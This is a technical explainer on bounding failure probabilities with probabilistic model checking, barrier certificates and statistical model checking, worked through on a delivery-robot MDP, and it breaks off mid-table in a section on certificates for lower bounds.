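# Bounding the probability of failure: probabilistic model checking, stochastic barrier certificates and statistical model checking

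## What does it mean to bound a probability of failure?

Probabilistic verification, a field between computer science and control theory, studies systems whose behaviour depends partly on chance, such as hardware with parts that break at random or a radio link that loses messages. Such a system can nearly always fail in some unlucky run, so it is usually impossible to prove that it never fails. The useful result is a bound, which is a number that the probability of failure does not exceed. Probabilistic model checking computes the probability itself on a finite mathematical model. Barrier certificates prove an upper limit on it with a single inequality, and statistical model checking estimates it from simulated runs.

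Part of the demand for such numbers comes from industrial standards. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025), a survey of applications, describes "safety integrity levels", which set acceptable probabilities or rates of failure for safety-critical equipment. In one early application it cites, engineers checked two airbag system designs against the relevant standards and traced the causes of the violations they found.

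### States, chance and horizons

A model has a set of states, and time moves in steps. A state describes everything about the system at one moment that affects what happens next. The states that count as failure form the unsafe set.

In the simplest model, a Markov chain, the next state comes from a probability distribution that depends only on the present state. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker's *Probabilistic Model Checking*, an earlier textbook chapter with the same main title, defines a chain by its states, an initial state, a matrix of transition probabilities, and labels that mark states of interest, such as "hazard". Each row of the matrix sums to 1 because the system must either move to another state or stay in its present one.

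The condition "only on the present state" restricts what a model can represent. For example, a model with the single state "running" cannot represent a motor that fails more often once it is hot, because the chance of failure depends on how long the motor has been running. The modeller can fix this by adding the temperature to the state, but this makes the model larger.

A path is a sequence of states that the chain can pass through, and the probability of a finite path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The failure probability is the total probability of all the paths that enter the unsafe set. It depends on the horizon, the number of steps over which failure counts, so it means very little unless the horizon is stated. For example, a system that fails with probability one in a million at every step has about a 0.1 percent probability of failing within a thousand steps, but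 fails with probability 1 over an unbounded horizon.

Models often include a second kind of quantity, the expected reward. The modeller attaches a number to each state or step, adds the numbers along each path, and averages the totals over all paths, weighting each by its probability. A reward often measures something undesirable, such as energy used or packets lost. The failure probability is a special case, because if the first entry into the unsafe set earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the expected total equals the probability of ever failing. If every visit earns the reward, the total is the expected number of visits, which can be larger than 1. For a robot on a small grid, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a property that limits the expected number of visits to a hazard square to 4.5.

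### Choices, and a delivery robot

Most systems of interest also involve decisions. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a Markov chain with choices. In each state, something picks an available action, which determines the probability distribution of the next state. Baier, Hermanns and Katoen, in *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*, trace the model to a problem Richard Bellman posed in 1957. A machine randomly produces perfect or defective items and sometimes breaks down at random, and its owner has to decide when to inspect it, repair it or wait.

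The choices in an MDP can represent the decisions of an owner or a controller, but a modeller can also use them for anything that has no sensible probability, such as the order in which parallel programs run or an attacker's next move.

A policy (also called a "strategy", "scheduler" or "adversary") is a rule that picks the action in each situation. It may depend on the whole history so far or only on the present state, in which case it is memoryless. It may also choose actions at random. Once the policy is fixed, the MDP has no choices left to resolve and becomes a Markov chain.

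The running example is a delivery robot that has to get down a corridor to its dock. The corridor runs alongside a drop. The robot has four states: corridor, edge, fallen and docked. Only fallen is unsafe, and both fallen and docked are final.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| corridor | fast | docked 0.9, edge 0.1 |
| corridor | slow | docked 0.5, corridor 0.48, edge 0.02 |
| edge | no choice | corridor 0.9, fallen 0.1 |
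| docked | no choice | docked 1 |
| fallen | no choice | fallen 1 |

Under "fast", the path from corridor to edge to fallen has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The failure probability over an unbounded horizon is larger, because the robot usually gets back from the edge to the corridor, where it may stray again. It can go back and forth any number of times before it docks or falls, so infinitely many paths end in a fall, and the failure probability is the sum of their probabilities.

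It is also hard to tell at a glance which action is safer. "Slow" cuts the chance of reaching the edge on a given step from 0.1 to 0.02, but it leaves the robot in the corridor almost half the time, exposed to the same risk on the next step. A reward of 1 for every step before the robot docks or falls would measure the other part of the trade-off, how long the trip takes.

Checking only whether a fall is possible would not help here, since a fall is possible under both actions. Stephen Prajna, who developed barrier certificates, made the same point about systems with random disturbances in his doctoral thesis, *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* (2005). He observed that treating every disturbance as if it might take its worst value usually leads to the verdict "unsafe", and that it is more natural to bound a probability.

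### Every policy, or one policy

An MDP's failure probability depends on the policy, so anyone who quotes a bound has to say which policies it covers.

One option is to bound the failure probability over all policies. The worst-case failure probability is the largest value that any policy can produce (strictly, the least upper bound of those values). If it is below 2 percent, the robot falls with probability below 2 percent whatever its software does, provided the software picks only from the listed actions, so nobody has to read or trust the software. Properties in MDP model checking are normally defined over all policies in this way. Kwiatkowska and colleagues count a statement such as "the probability of failure is below *p*" as true only if it holds under every policy.

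The alternative is to fix a single policy, such as "always slow", and bound the failure probability of the resulting Markov chain. That probability is at most the worst case over all policies and may be far smaller. But the bound holds only for that policy. If an engineer updates the robot's software so that it sometimes goes fast, that bound no longer applies, whereas a bound over every policy still does.

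A designer may also search for the policy with the smallest failure probability, a task known as synthesis. The resulting probability again applies to one policy. Minimising failure alone can produce a useless policy. If the robot had a third action, "wait", that always kept it in the corridor, the safest policy would be to wait for ever and deliver nothing. This is one reason designers combine a limit on failure with a reward for completing the job.

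Even the robot has a very large set of policies, because a policy may choose differently each time the robot returns to the corridor. But Baier and colleagues note that, for an unbounded horizon on a finite MDP, some memoryless policy that makes no random choices always attains the maximum. It is therefore enough to check the robot's two policies of that type, always fast and always slow.

Over a finite horizon, the best choice can depend on how many steps remain. In an example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a robot on a grid has three steps to reach a goal. If it arrives in a certain square after one step, its best move is east, which reaches a goal with probability 0.9. If it arrives in the same square after two steps, it should go west, because only that move can still reach a goal in time.

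### States that nobody can list

A table can list the robot's four states, but not every position and speed of a real robot, because these are real numbers and there are infinitely many of them. The usual description is instead an equation, xₙ₊₁ = f(xₙ, wₙ), where xₙ is the state at step n, wₙ is random noise, and the function f gives the next state. If the noise terms are independent and identically distributed, this is still a Markov chain, with the equation in place of the matrix. The unsafe set becomes a region, such as every position beyond the edge of the drop. If there are actions, f also takes the action as an input, and fixing a policy removes that input.

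Harold Kushner, an applied mathematician who founded much of the theory of such systems, used this form to model prices. In *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability* (Kushner, 1974), the next price depends on the present price and a random disturbance in supply. The price would settle at a stable value without the disturbance, but Kushner expected that the disturbance would keep it from ever settling. Convergence is therefore often the wrong property to look for. We can still bound the probability that the price ever goes beyond a given level, which is the relevant quantity for safety.

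### Three kinds of answer

Probabilistic model checking computes a number for the probability of failure. A program builds the full table of states and transitions, sets up equations for the failure probability from each state, and solves them, for example by repeated updating. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for the model checker Storm, describes the output as the probability "up to some precision guarantee", so in practice it carries a small numerical tolerance. The method requires that the number of states is finite, that the table fits in the computer's memory, and that every probability in it is known. The user has to keep the model finite, and models grow quickly. The tutorial's example is a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit from the trees before a raven arrives. With two trees of two fruits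 each, the model has 90 states, and the full game, with four trees of four fruits each, has around 22,500.

A barrier certificate gives an upper bound *b* on the failure probability. The certificate is a function of the state that is large on the unsafe set and, on average, grows little or not at all from one step to the next. A system that starts where the function is small is therefore unlikely to reach the unsafe set. The method does not require listing states or following paths, so it works for the infinite state spaces of the previous section. It does require finding a suitable function and knowing f and the noise distribution well enough to check the condition on average growth. That condition must hold throughout the region in question, not only at sampled points. Because *b* is only an upper bound, a certificate for *b* = 0.2 is compatible with a true failure probability of 0.19 or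 of one in a billion. A failed search for a certificate is not evidence that the system is dangerous.

Statistical model checking estimates the probability of failure, or decides whether it is below a threshold, with a limit on the chance of error. A simulator produces many random runs, and the program counts the failures. In *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, Younes and Simmons let the user set two limits, one on the chance of rejecting a true property and one on the chance of accepting a false one. If both are 1 percent, then in the long run at most about one verdict in a hundred is wrong, leaving aside cases where the true probability is almost exactly at the threshold. These limits describe the procedure's error rate over repeated use, and no number of runs makes a particular verdict certain.

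Statistical model checking needs only a source of sample runs, and the set of states may be infinite. PRISM's *Statistical Model Checking*, a page in the manual of a widely used model checker, recommends sampling for very large models because the simulator never has to build the whole model. The method assumes that the runs are independent, that the simulator draws them with the right probabilities, and that each run can be classed as a success or failure in finite time, which usually means a finite horizon. It also needs one fixed policy, because the simulator cannot take a step until the policy picks an action. In their 2025 survey, Kwiatkowska and colleagues accordingly find that the method works particularly well on Markov chains, which have no choices of action.

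Each of these answers is a statement about the model, which for statistical model checking is the simulator. If the floor beside the drop is wet and the real robot falls from the edge three times in ten, a bound computed with a probability of 0.1 is still correct for the table above but can't be relied on in the corridor. The same is true if the modeller left something out, such as a passer-by who knocks the robot over.

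Formal analysis can catch errors of reasoning within a model. When researchers used PRISM to study a fault-tolerant circuit design, they found a mistake in an earlier pen-and-paper analysis. Kwiatkowska and colleagues show that this mistake could make the circuit look either more or less reliable than it was. But only data from the real system can reveal an error in the probabilities that go into the model.

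### Origins

The work behind barrier certificates is the oldest of the three lines of research. Engineers had long used Liapunov functions, which resemble an energy that only decreases, to prove that a system without noise settles down. In the 1960s Kushner extended the idea to random systems, using such functions in the technical report *Stochastic Stability and the Design of Feedback Controls* to bound the probability that a path ever leaves a given set. In a random system the function can rise on some steps, so the theory requires only that its expected next value is never above its present value. Probabilists call such a quantity a supermartingale, and Kushner compared it to a gambler's fortune in an unfair game.

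Probabilistic model checking began separately in the 1980s, when computer scientists set out to prove that randomised algorithms were correct. They wrote their requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for claims such as "the system never enters a hazard state". During the 1990s others added probabilities to the language, first for discrete-time Markov chains and MDPs and then, late in the decade, for continuous-time Markov chains.

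Younes and Simmons published their sampling method in 2002. *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004) combined Kushner's supermartingales with convex optimisation, so that a computer could search for the barrier function and the bound together for systems described by polynomials. Prajna described this as the first computational method to give a verifiable upper bound on the probability of reaching the unsafe set.

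## How does a model checker compute the worst-case probability of failure?

A probabilistic model checker builds the table of states, searches the graph of transitions for states whose failure probability is exactly 0 or 1, and then solves the equations. The delivery robot model is small enough to work through every stage by hand.

### Describing the system and building its states

Nobody writes out a table with a million rows. The user writes a short description in a modelling language, and the model checker generates the table from it. In PRISM's language the robot needs only a few lines:

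```
mdp
module robot
  s : [0..3] init 0;  // 0 corridor, 1 edge, 2 fallen, 3 docked
  [fast] s=0 -> 0.9:(s'=3) + 0.1:(s'=1);
  [slow] s=0 -> 0.5:(s'=3) + 0.48:(s'=0) + 0.02:(s'=1);
  [] s=1 -> 0.9:(s'=0) + 0.1:(s'=2);
  [] s>1 -> true;
endmodule
label "fallen" = s=2;
```

A line that starts with square brackets gives the name of an action (if it has one), the condition under which the action is available, and the possible next values of s with their probabilities. The program begins in the initial state, applies every available action and records each new state it reaches. It repeats this from the new states until it finds no more. Users of Storm can also describe a model in Python with the library Stormvogel, which Volk and colleagues use throughout their tutorial. Stormvogel stops searching at a size limit, which the user can raise, because the search would never end on a model with, for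 example, an unlimited counter.

The user writes the requirement in temporal logic. Given the query `Pmax=? [F "fallen"]`, the model checker computes the largest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching a state labeled "fallen" (`F` means "eventually"). Given `P<0.02 [F "fallen"]`, it answers yes or no, depending on whether that probability is below 2 percent.

### Finding the certain cases

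The program can find the values of some states without arithmetic. To find the states that cannot fail under any policy, it starts from the unsafe set and repeatedly adds every state with at least one action that can lead into the set. Any state left outside has a worst-case failure probability of 0. For the robot, the search starts from fallen, adds edge, then adds corridor, and stops, so docked has a value of 0. A more elaborate search finds the states from which some policy fails with certainty, which here is only fallen.

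When the user wants the smallest failure probability instead of the largest, the search adds a state only if every action available there can lead into the set. If some action cannot, a policy that minimizes the failure probability would choose it.

These searches depend only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities. Settling these states first can reduce rounding errors and shorten the numerical work that follows (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2011, *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*).

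### The Bellman equations

Write x(s) for the worst-case failure probability from state s, and P(s, a, s′) for the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a. The values satisfy the Bellman equations:

- x(s) = 1 if s is unsafe
- x(s) = 0 if no policy can reach the unsafe set from s
- x(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′) for every other state

The third line sets the failure probability from s to the average of the failure probabilities of its possible successors, under the action that makes this average largest. The equations for the smallest failure probability use "min" instead of "max" and assign 0 to every state from which at least one policy avoids failure altogether.

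The robot has two unknown values:

- x(edge) = 0.9 · x(corridor) + 0.1
- x(corridor) = max{ 0.1 · x(edge), 0.48 · x(corridor) + 0.02 · x(edge) }

The first term in the maximum is for "fast" and the second is for "slow". Under "always fast", substituting the first equation into the second gives x(corridor) = 0.09 · x(corridor) + 0.01, so x(corridor) = 0.01/0.91, or about 0.0110. Under "always slow", the same substitution gives x(corridor) = 0.498 · x(corridor) + 0.002, so x(corridor) = 0.002/0.502, or about 0.0040. The worst case is therefore "always fast", which is nearly three times as likely to fail as "always slow". Its failure probability of 0.0110 is below 2 percent, so the robot meets the requirement.

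Expected rewards obey similar equations. If r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, the largest expected total before the system reaches a target set satisfies:

- x(s) = 0 if s is in the target set
- x(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′) ] for every other state

The program again starts with a graph search, this time to remove every state from which some policy might never reach the target, because the usual convention makes the maximum infinite there. With a reward of 1 per step and the target {docked, fallen}, the robot's trip takes an average of 1.1/0.91 ≈ 1.2 steps under "always fast" and 1.02/0.502 ≈ 2.0 steps under "always slow", so the safer policy takes about two-thirds longer.

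### Value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming

Trying every memoryless policy works for the robot, which has only two. A model with 100 states and two actions in each has 2¹⁰⁰ memoryless policies, so model checkers use other methods.

Value iteration starts with 1 for the unsafe states and 0 for all others, and then applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equations (the Bellman operator) again and again. For the robot's worst case, the first rounds are:

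| Round | x(corridor) | x(edge) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.109 |
| 4 | 0.0109 | 0.109 |
| 5 | 0.0109 | 0.10981 |
| 6 | 0.010981 | 0.10981 |

In round 2, for example, "fast" gives the corridor 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and "slow" gives 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, so the program keeps 0.01. The value after round n is the largest probability of falling within n steps, so n rounds give the answer for a finite horizon of n steps. For an unbounded horizon, the values rise towards 0.010989… without reaching it, so the program needs a rule for when to stop. Many programs have stopped once the values hardly changed between rounds, but a small change does not prove that the values are close to the answer.

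The number of rounds depends much more on a model's structure than on its size. In tests by Forejt and colleagues, a model of a network protocol with about 1.5 million states needed 59 rounds and a quarter of a second, while a model of a randomised consensus protocol with 166,000 states needed 70,681 rounds and about six minutes. Gauss–Seidel value iteration, a common variant that uses each new value immediately instead of waiting for the next round, roughly halved the time on the consensus protocol.

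Policy iteration picks a whole policy, computes the failure probabilities of the resulting Markov chain, and switches actions in any state where another action would give a higher value. It then repeats with the new policy. Suppose it starts with "always slow", where x(corridor) is 0.0040 and x(edge) is 0.1036. "Fast" would give the corridor 0.1 × 0.1036, about 0.0104, so it switches. Under "always fast" the values are 0.0110 and 0.1099, and going slow would give the corridor only 0.0075, so it stops. The procedure must end because every switch strictly increases the probability of failure and there are finitely many policies. On the consensus protocol it examined only six policies, but it was no faster than Gauss–Seidel because solving the Markov chain for each one took so long.

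Linear programming, the minimisation or maximisation of a weighted sum under linear constraints, solves for all the values together. A maximum is not linear, but "at least as large as each of the options" is a set of linear inequalities. The program for the worst-case failure probability is:

- minimise Σₛ x(s)
- subject to x(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and x(s) = 0 if s cannot reach the unsafe set
- x(s) ≥ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′) for every other state s and every action a available in s
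- 0 ≤ x(s) ≤ 1 for every s

Any numbers that satisfy these constraints are upper bounds on the true failure probabilities, and minimising their sum gives the exact values. For the robot, the constraints are x(edge) ≥ 0.9 · x(corridor) + 0.1, x(corridor) ≥ 0.1 · x(edge) and x(corridor) ≥ 0.48 · x(corridor) + 0.02 · x(edge). The smallest solution has x(corridor) = 0.01/0.91, as before. To find the smallest failure probability, the model checker maximises the sum instead, with ≤ in place of ≥ in the constraints on actions.

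### End components and false solutions

The Bellman equations can have solutions that are not failure probabilities. Give the robot the "wait" action from earlier, which always keeps it in the corridor. The corridor's equation becomes

x(corridor) = max{ 0.1 · x(edge), 0.48 · x(corridor) + 0.02 · x(edge), x(corridor) }.

Waiting never makes the robot fall, so the true worst case is still 0.0110. But x(corridor) = 1 and x(edge) = 1 also satisfy the equations, which would mean the robot is certain to fall. Every value of x(corridor) from 0.0110 up to 1 works, provided x(edge) matches it. The new term is x(corridor) itself, so the equation for x(corridor) holds whenever its value is at least as large as the other two terms.

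The corridor with its "wait" action is an end component, which is a set of states where some policy can keep the system forever and still move it from any state in the set to any other. In a larger end component, such as two rooms that a robot can shuttle between forever, each state's value can depend on the other's in the same way.

The worst-case failure probability is always the smallest solution. Value iteration from 0 converges to it, and the linear program minimises, so both give the right answer despite "wait". Value iteration from 1 gives the wrong answer, because x(corridor) stays at 1. This is a problem for interval iteration, which approaches the answer from both above and below. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) therefore requires preprocessing of the end components to guarantee that the two bounds meet.

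End components also make it harder to extract a worst-case policy. At the true solution, "wait" and "fast" both have the value 0.0110 in the corridor. A program that picks any action with the largest value may pick "wait", under which the robot never falls. Forejt and colleagues avoid this by changing the action in a state only if the new one has a strictly larger value.

For the smallest failure probability, the error is in the opposite direction. With "wait" available, the true minimum is 0, but every value of x(corridor) from 0 to 0.0040 solves the equations, and a linear program that maximises would return 0.0040. The graph search prevents this by setting x(corridor) to 0 in advance, since a policy can wait in the corridor for ever. Once all such states have the value 0, the equations for the minimum have exactly one solution.

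For the maximum, the usual fix is to merge each end component into a single state and remove the actions that always stay inside it. In *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025), an end component that the system can never leave becomes part of a safe final state, and any other becomes a single state that keeps the actions that can leave it. The robot loses its "wait" action, and its equations have one solution again.

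### Requirements that depend on the past

Some requirements depend on the sequence of states visited, so they can't be expressed as a set of bad states. Suppose the robot may visit the edge at most once. The second visit violates the requirement, but the model is in the same state, "edge", as on the first visit.

The model checker handles this with an automaton, a small machine that follows the run and records the relevant history. Here it needs three modes: no visit, one visit and two visits. The model checker then forms the product of the model and the automaton, whose states are pairs such as (corridor, one visit). The pairs with the mode "two visits" form an ordinary unsafe set, so the methods above apply unchanged. The worst policy is "always fast". It reaches the edge with probability 0.1, gets back with probability 0.9 and reaches the edge again with probability 0.1, so the worst-case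 probability of violation is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009.

Other requirements concern the whole infinite run, for example that a robot keeps returning to its charger forever. No finite run can show whether such a requirement holds, so the model checker uses a Rabin automaton, which accepts or rejects a run according to which modes keep recurring. With probability 1, the states that a run visits infinitely often form an end component. The model checker therefore finds the end components of the product that meet the automaton's condition, marks their states, and computes the largest probability of reaching a marked state.

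Kwiatkowska and colleagues apply this to their grid robot, which must avoid a hazard square and visit a goal square infinitely often. Under the best policy, the robot heads south at the start and lands with probability 0.1 in a square from which it can shuttle to and from the goal forever, so the maximum probability of meeting the requirement is 0.1. To find the smallest probability of meeting a requirement, the program computes the largest probability of violating it and subtracts that from 1.

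A memoryless policy on the product becomes a policy with limited memory on the original model, because it must track the automaton's mode. For complicated requirements, the amount of computation is doubly exponential in the length of the formula but only polynomial in the size of the model, according to Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022) in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*. Simple requirements such as "never fall" need no automaton, and the amount of computation is linear in the length of the formula.

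### Running times in theory

Linear programming has a theoretical advantage because interior-point methods solve linear programs in polynomial time, whereas value iteration and policy iteration take exponential time on some models.

The difficulty for value iteration is that failure probabilities aren't discounted, so a failure after a million steps counts as much as a failure after one. Operations research and reinforcement learning usually multiply rewards by a fixed factor below 1 for each step of delay. With that discount, each round of value iteration shrinks the error by at least the same factor, and for any fixed factor the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

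The revised *Practitioner's Guide* discussed below contains a model that shows the effect. Its core is a chain of n moves, each of which succeeds with probability ½ and otherwise sends the system back to the start. With n = 20, the value of the starting state stays at 0 until round 20, when it rises to about one in a million, and then keeps rising slowly. Chatterjee, JafariRaviz and colleagues (2025) note in *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* that all earlier variants of value iteration need exponentially many updates in the worst case, even on Markov chains. Their variant guesses the values of a few well-chosen states and checks the guesses with Bellman updates, which makes the number of updates subexponential for Markov chains. All the variants took similar times on most of the 474 benchmark models, and theirs was the fastest on 86.

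Tool developers still prefer value iteration. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, this is because it needs only enough memory for a list of values and can work on compressed representations of very large models.

### Running times in practice

PRISM, Storm and the Modest Toolset are widely used tools. PRISM dates from 2001, and version 4.10, released in January 2026, added support for a new binary file format for Markov models. Storm is open source, about a decade old and known for its speed, and it has a growing set of Python libraries. The Modest Toolset has its own modelling language and a model checker, mcsta, which offers value iteration and linear programming but not policy iteration. Storm and mcsta both read JANI, an exchange format that lets users run the same model on different tools.

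*The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses Storm and mcsta to find out which algorithm works best. It compares variants of all three methods, with ten solvers for the linear programs, on three sets of benchmarks. The main set has 80 models, chosen so that for each one at least one algorithm needed more than five seconds and at least one finished within two minutes. The second is the much larger collection from which those 80 came, and the third has 200 numerically difficult models from a runtime-monitoring application. Each run had four processor cores and 15 minutes, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 0.1 percent of a reference value.

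The ranking was nearly the reverse of the theoretical one. Storm's optimistic value iteration solved 77 of the 80 models. This variant runs ordinary value iteration first, guesses an upper bound slightly above the result, and then checks the guess. Interval iteration also solved 77, and plain value iteration solved 74, with some wrong answers. The best linear programming solver, the commercial program Gurobi, solved 47 at its default settings and at most 56 with extra processor threads. The best open-source one, HiGHS, solved 38. Policy iteration did much better when Hartmanns and colleagues gave it a starting policy from a short run of value iteration. In that form, it also did well on the larger collection.

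They conclude that optimistic value iteration is a sensible default, but no algorithm was best everywhere. On the 200 monitoring models, value iteration did clearly worse than policy iteration and linear programming. Those models have many transitions back to the initial state, much like the chain with n = 20, so the exponential worst case can matter in practice.

Running time also depended on details other than the choice of algorithm. Switching from Storm's version of an algorithm to mcsta's could change the running time as much as switching to a different variant. Storing the states in random order made value iteration two to eight times slower. Even the graph search for states with probability 0 or 1, which normally saves time, slowed mcsta down on some models. Hartmanns and colleagues suggest that anyone who has to check one slow model repeatedly try a few configurations rather than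 rely on the default. They found that choosing among four came close to the best available time on most of the 80 models.

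## How can a computed bound be checked independently of the program that produced it?

The solvers in the previous section sometimes return wrong answers, and users cannot detect the error from the probability alone. Developers can prove that a solver is correct, or they can have it output a certificate that a much simpler program can use to check the answer.

### How solvers go wrong

The slow chain in the previous section is the core of a family of MDPs that Hartmanns and colleagues designed to be hard for every algorithm. The system starts between two chains, each n moves long, one ending in failure and the other ending safely. From the start, the action "move" leads into each chain with probability ½. Within a chain, it takes the system one step further with probability ½ and otherwise back to the start. The action "jump" takes the system straight to one of the two ends, each with probability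 ½.

The worst policy always moves, except in the last state before the safe end, where it jumps. On each trip from the start, the system is equally likely to reach the last state of either chain. It fails with probability ½ from the state next to the failure end, and otherwise starts again. If it reaches the state next to the safe end, it jumps and is equally likely to fail or end safely. Failure is therefore twice as likely as a safe end, so the largest failure probability is 2/3. By symmetry, the smallest is 1/3.

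With n = 20, plain value iteration in both Storm and mcsta returned 0.500 for the largest probability and 0.247 for the smallest. The first error arises because jumping gives a probability of 0.5 in every state, which value iteration finds almost at once. Moving then gives 0.75 in the state next to the failure end and 0.625 one state further back. The gain over 0.5 keeps halving with each state back toward the start, where it is smaller than one in a million, so a program that stops at changes of that size returns 0.500. For the smallest probability, the value at the start rises from 0 so slowly that the program stops about three-quarters of the way to 1/3.

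A small change between rounds can therefore mean that the values are nearly right, or just that progress is slow. If each round closes one millionth of the remaining gap, a gap of 0.3 shrinks by less than a millionth per round, and the program stops with an error of 0.3. With a stricter threshold, the same problem still occurs in longer chains.

Linear programming and policy iteration are exact in theory, but their usual implementations round numbers and failed on the same models. All nine floating-point linear programming solvers that Hartmanns and colleagues tried gave wrong answers for large enough n. COPT, CPLEX and Gurobi were within 0.01 of the right answer only up to n = 18, Storm's policy iteration up to n = 20, and SoPlex, the best of the nine solvers, up to n = 34. Beyond these limits, most of them returned about ½ for both probabilities. Tightening Gurobi's tolerances from the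 default of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹, the strictest it accepts, raised its limit from 18 to 28. Storm's exact arithmetic gave correct results but took longer.

Policy iteration can also magnify errors. Hartmanns and colleagues prove this with an MDP in which one action is worth 0.1 and another is worth 0.5 only if the policy keeps choosing it. Policy iteration evaluates each action as if the old policy took over after one step, so the better action appears only slightly better. A tiny error in the values can hide that difference, and the algorithm then stops and returns 0.1.

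Algorithms and their implementations can also contain ordinary mistakes. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* gives two examples. The published pseudocode for an algorithm meant to replace unsound value iteration had an omission that affected only one of 78 benchmark models. The mcsta code for interval iteration on expected rewards failed to converge on some inputs.

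### Closing in from both sides

Interval iteration replaces the unsound stopping rule. It runs value iteration in parallel from two starting tables, one too low (0 everywhere except the unsafe states) and one too high (1 everywhere except the states that cannot fail). The Bellman operator is monotone, which means that raising some entries of a table never lowers any entry of the result. The operator also leaves the true failure probabilities unchanged. The true probabilities therefore lie between the two tables after every step, and the program stops when the tables are close enough.

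For the robot in the corridor, the worst-case bounds develop as follows:

| Round | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.0109 | 0.0719 |
| 6 | 0.01098 | 0.0220 |
| 8 | 0.01099 | 0.0120 |
| 10 | 0.01099 | 0.0111 |

By round 8 the upper bound is well below 2 percent, so the program could already confirm the requirement from the previous section.

Once the program has dealt with the end components, the theory gives a maximum number of rounds for the two bounds to come within a given distance of each other. The maximum depends on the smallest transition probability in the model and the number of steps needed to reach a final state. For the robot, the theory guarantees a gap below one in a million after 684 rounds, but the corridor's gap falls below that in round 14. On the two-chain model, interval iteration gives correct answers but can take too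 many rounds. For very large n, it can't finish in floating-point arithmetic because each improvement is too small for the computer to represent.

### A table that proves an upper bound

Interval iteration is sound in theory, but users still have to trust the code that implements it. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a certificate that removes most of the need for this trust, because anyone can check it in a single pass over the model.

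Write B for the Bellman operator that takes the worst action in each state. The certificate is a table x with one number between 0 and 1 for each state, and the condition is that B does not raise any entry:

B(x)(s) ≤ x(s) for every state s.

If this holds, x(s) is an upper bound on the failure probability from s under every policy. The proof is short:

1. Let x₀ be the table from which value iteration starts, with 1 for the unsafe states and 0 for all others. B always assigns 1 to unsafe states, so the condition forces x to be at least 1 there. Hence x₀ ≤ x.
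2. B is monotone, so B(x₀) ≤ B(x). By the condition, B(x) ≤ x. Hence B(x₀) ≤ x.
3. Repeating step 2 shows that every later round of value iteration also stays at or below x.
4. The rounds converge to the true failure probabilities, so these are at most x as well.

This argument is called fixed point induction. Chatterjee and colleagues derive it from the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which implies that if a monotone operator raises no entry of a table, then each entry is at least as large as the corresponding entry of the operator's least fixed point. The least fixed point of B is the table of true worst-case failure probabilities.

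Suppose somebody proposes the table corridor 0.012, edge 0.111, fallen 1, docked 0. The two final states pass immediately. The others need three small calculations:

| State | Action | Expected value after one step | Entry in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | fast | 0.1 × 0.111 = 0.0111 | 0.012 |
| corridor | slow | 0.48 × 0.012 + 0.02 × 0.111 = 0.00798 | 0.012 |
| edge | no choice | 0.9 × 0.012 + 0.1 = 0.1108 | 0.111 |

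No expected value is larger than the entry beside it, so no policy makes the robot fall with probability above 0.012. This check doesn't require solving an equation or knowing where the table came from. A table whose entries are too low fails the check. For example, if the table lists 0.010 for the corridor and 0.110 for the edge, "fast" gives an expected value of 0.011, which is larger than 0.010.

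Numbers that fail the check can still be valid bounds, because the check compares each entry with values computed from the entries, rather than with the true probability. If we raise the edge's entry from 0.111 to 0.13, every entry is still above its true value, but "fast" now gives 0.013, which is more than the corridor's entry, so the corridor fails.

The condition is the set of inequalities from the previous section's linear program, without the minimisation. Optimistic value iteration also uses it to check its guessed bounds. The next section applies the same inequality to continuous states.

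### Lower bounds need ranks

A lower bound can show how tight an upper bound is, or prove that a system violates its requirement. Reversing the inequality is not enough to certify a lower bound, because B(x) ≥ x implies only that x is at most the *greatest* fixed point of B, which can be far above the true probabilities.

For example, the robot's "wait" action in the previous section created a false solution that assigns 1 to corridor, edge and fallen and 0 to docked. This solution would pass the reversed check.

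Chatterjee and colleagues rule this out with a ranking function, a second table that gives each state a whole number or infinity. Unsafe states may have rank 0. For a lower bound on the largest failure probability, any other state s with a finite rank needs an action that keeps the expected value of x at or above x(s) and has some chance of leading to a state with a smaller rank. Every state with x(s) > 0 must have a finite rank.

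In the false table, waiting is the only action in the corridor with an expected value of at least 1, but it leads back to the corridor and so never reaches a state of smaller rank. The corridor's rank would have to be infinite, so the checker rejects the table. A valid table assigns 0.0109 to the corridor, 0.1098 to the edge, 1 to fallen and 0 to docked, with ranks 2, 1, 0 and infinity. Choosing "fast" in the corridor gives an expected value of 0.01098, which is at least 0.0109, and can lead to the edge, which has a smaller rank. The edge also passes the check. Together, the two certificates prove that the worst-case failure probability is between 0.0109 and 0.012.

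The ranks work because they implicitly describe a policy that picks, in each state, an action meeting both conditions. Under this policy, every state with a positive entry can reach the unsafe set. This rules out the false solutions, so the policy fails from state s with probability at least x(s).

For the smallest failure probability, the ranks have to allow for a policy that tries to avoid failure, so every action must have a chance of leading to a smaller rank:

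| Claim about state s | Condition on x | Condition on ranks |
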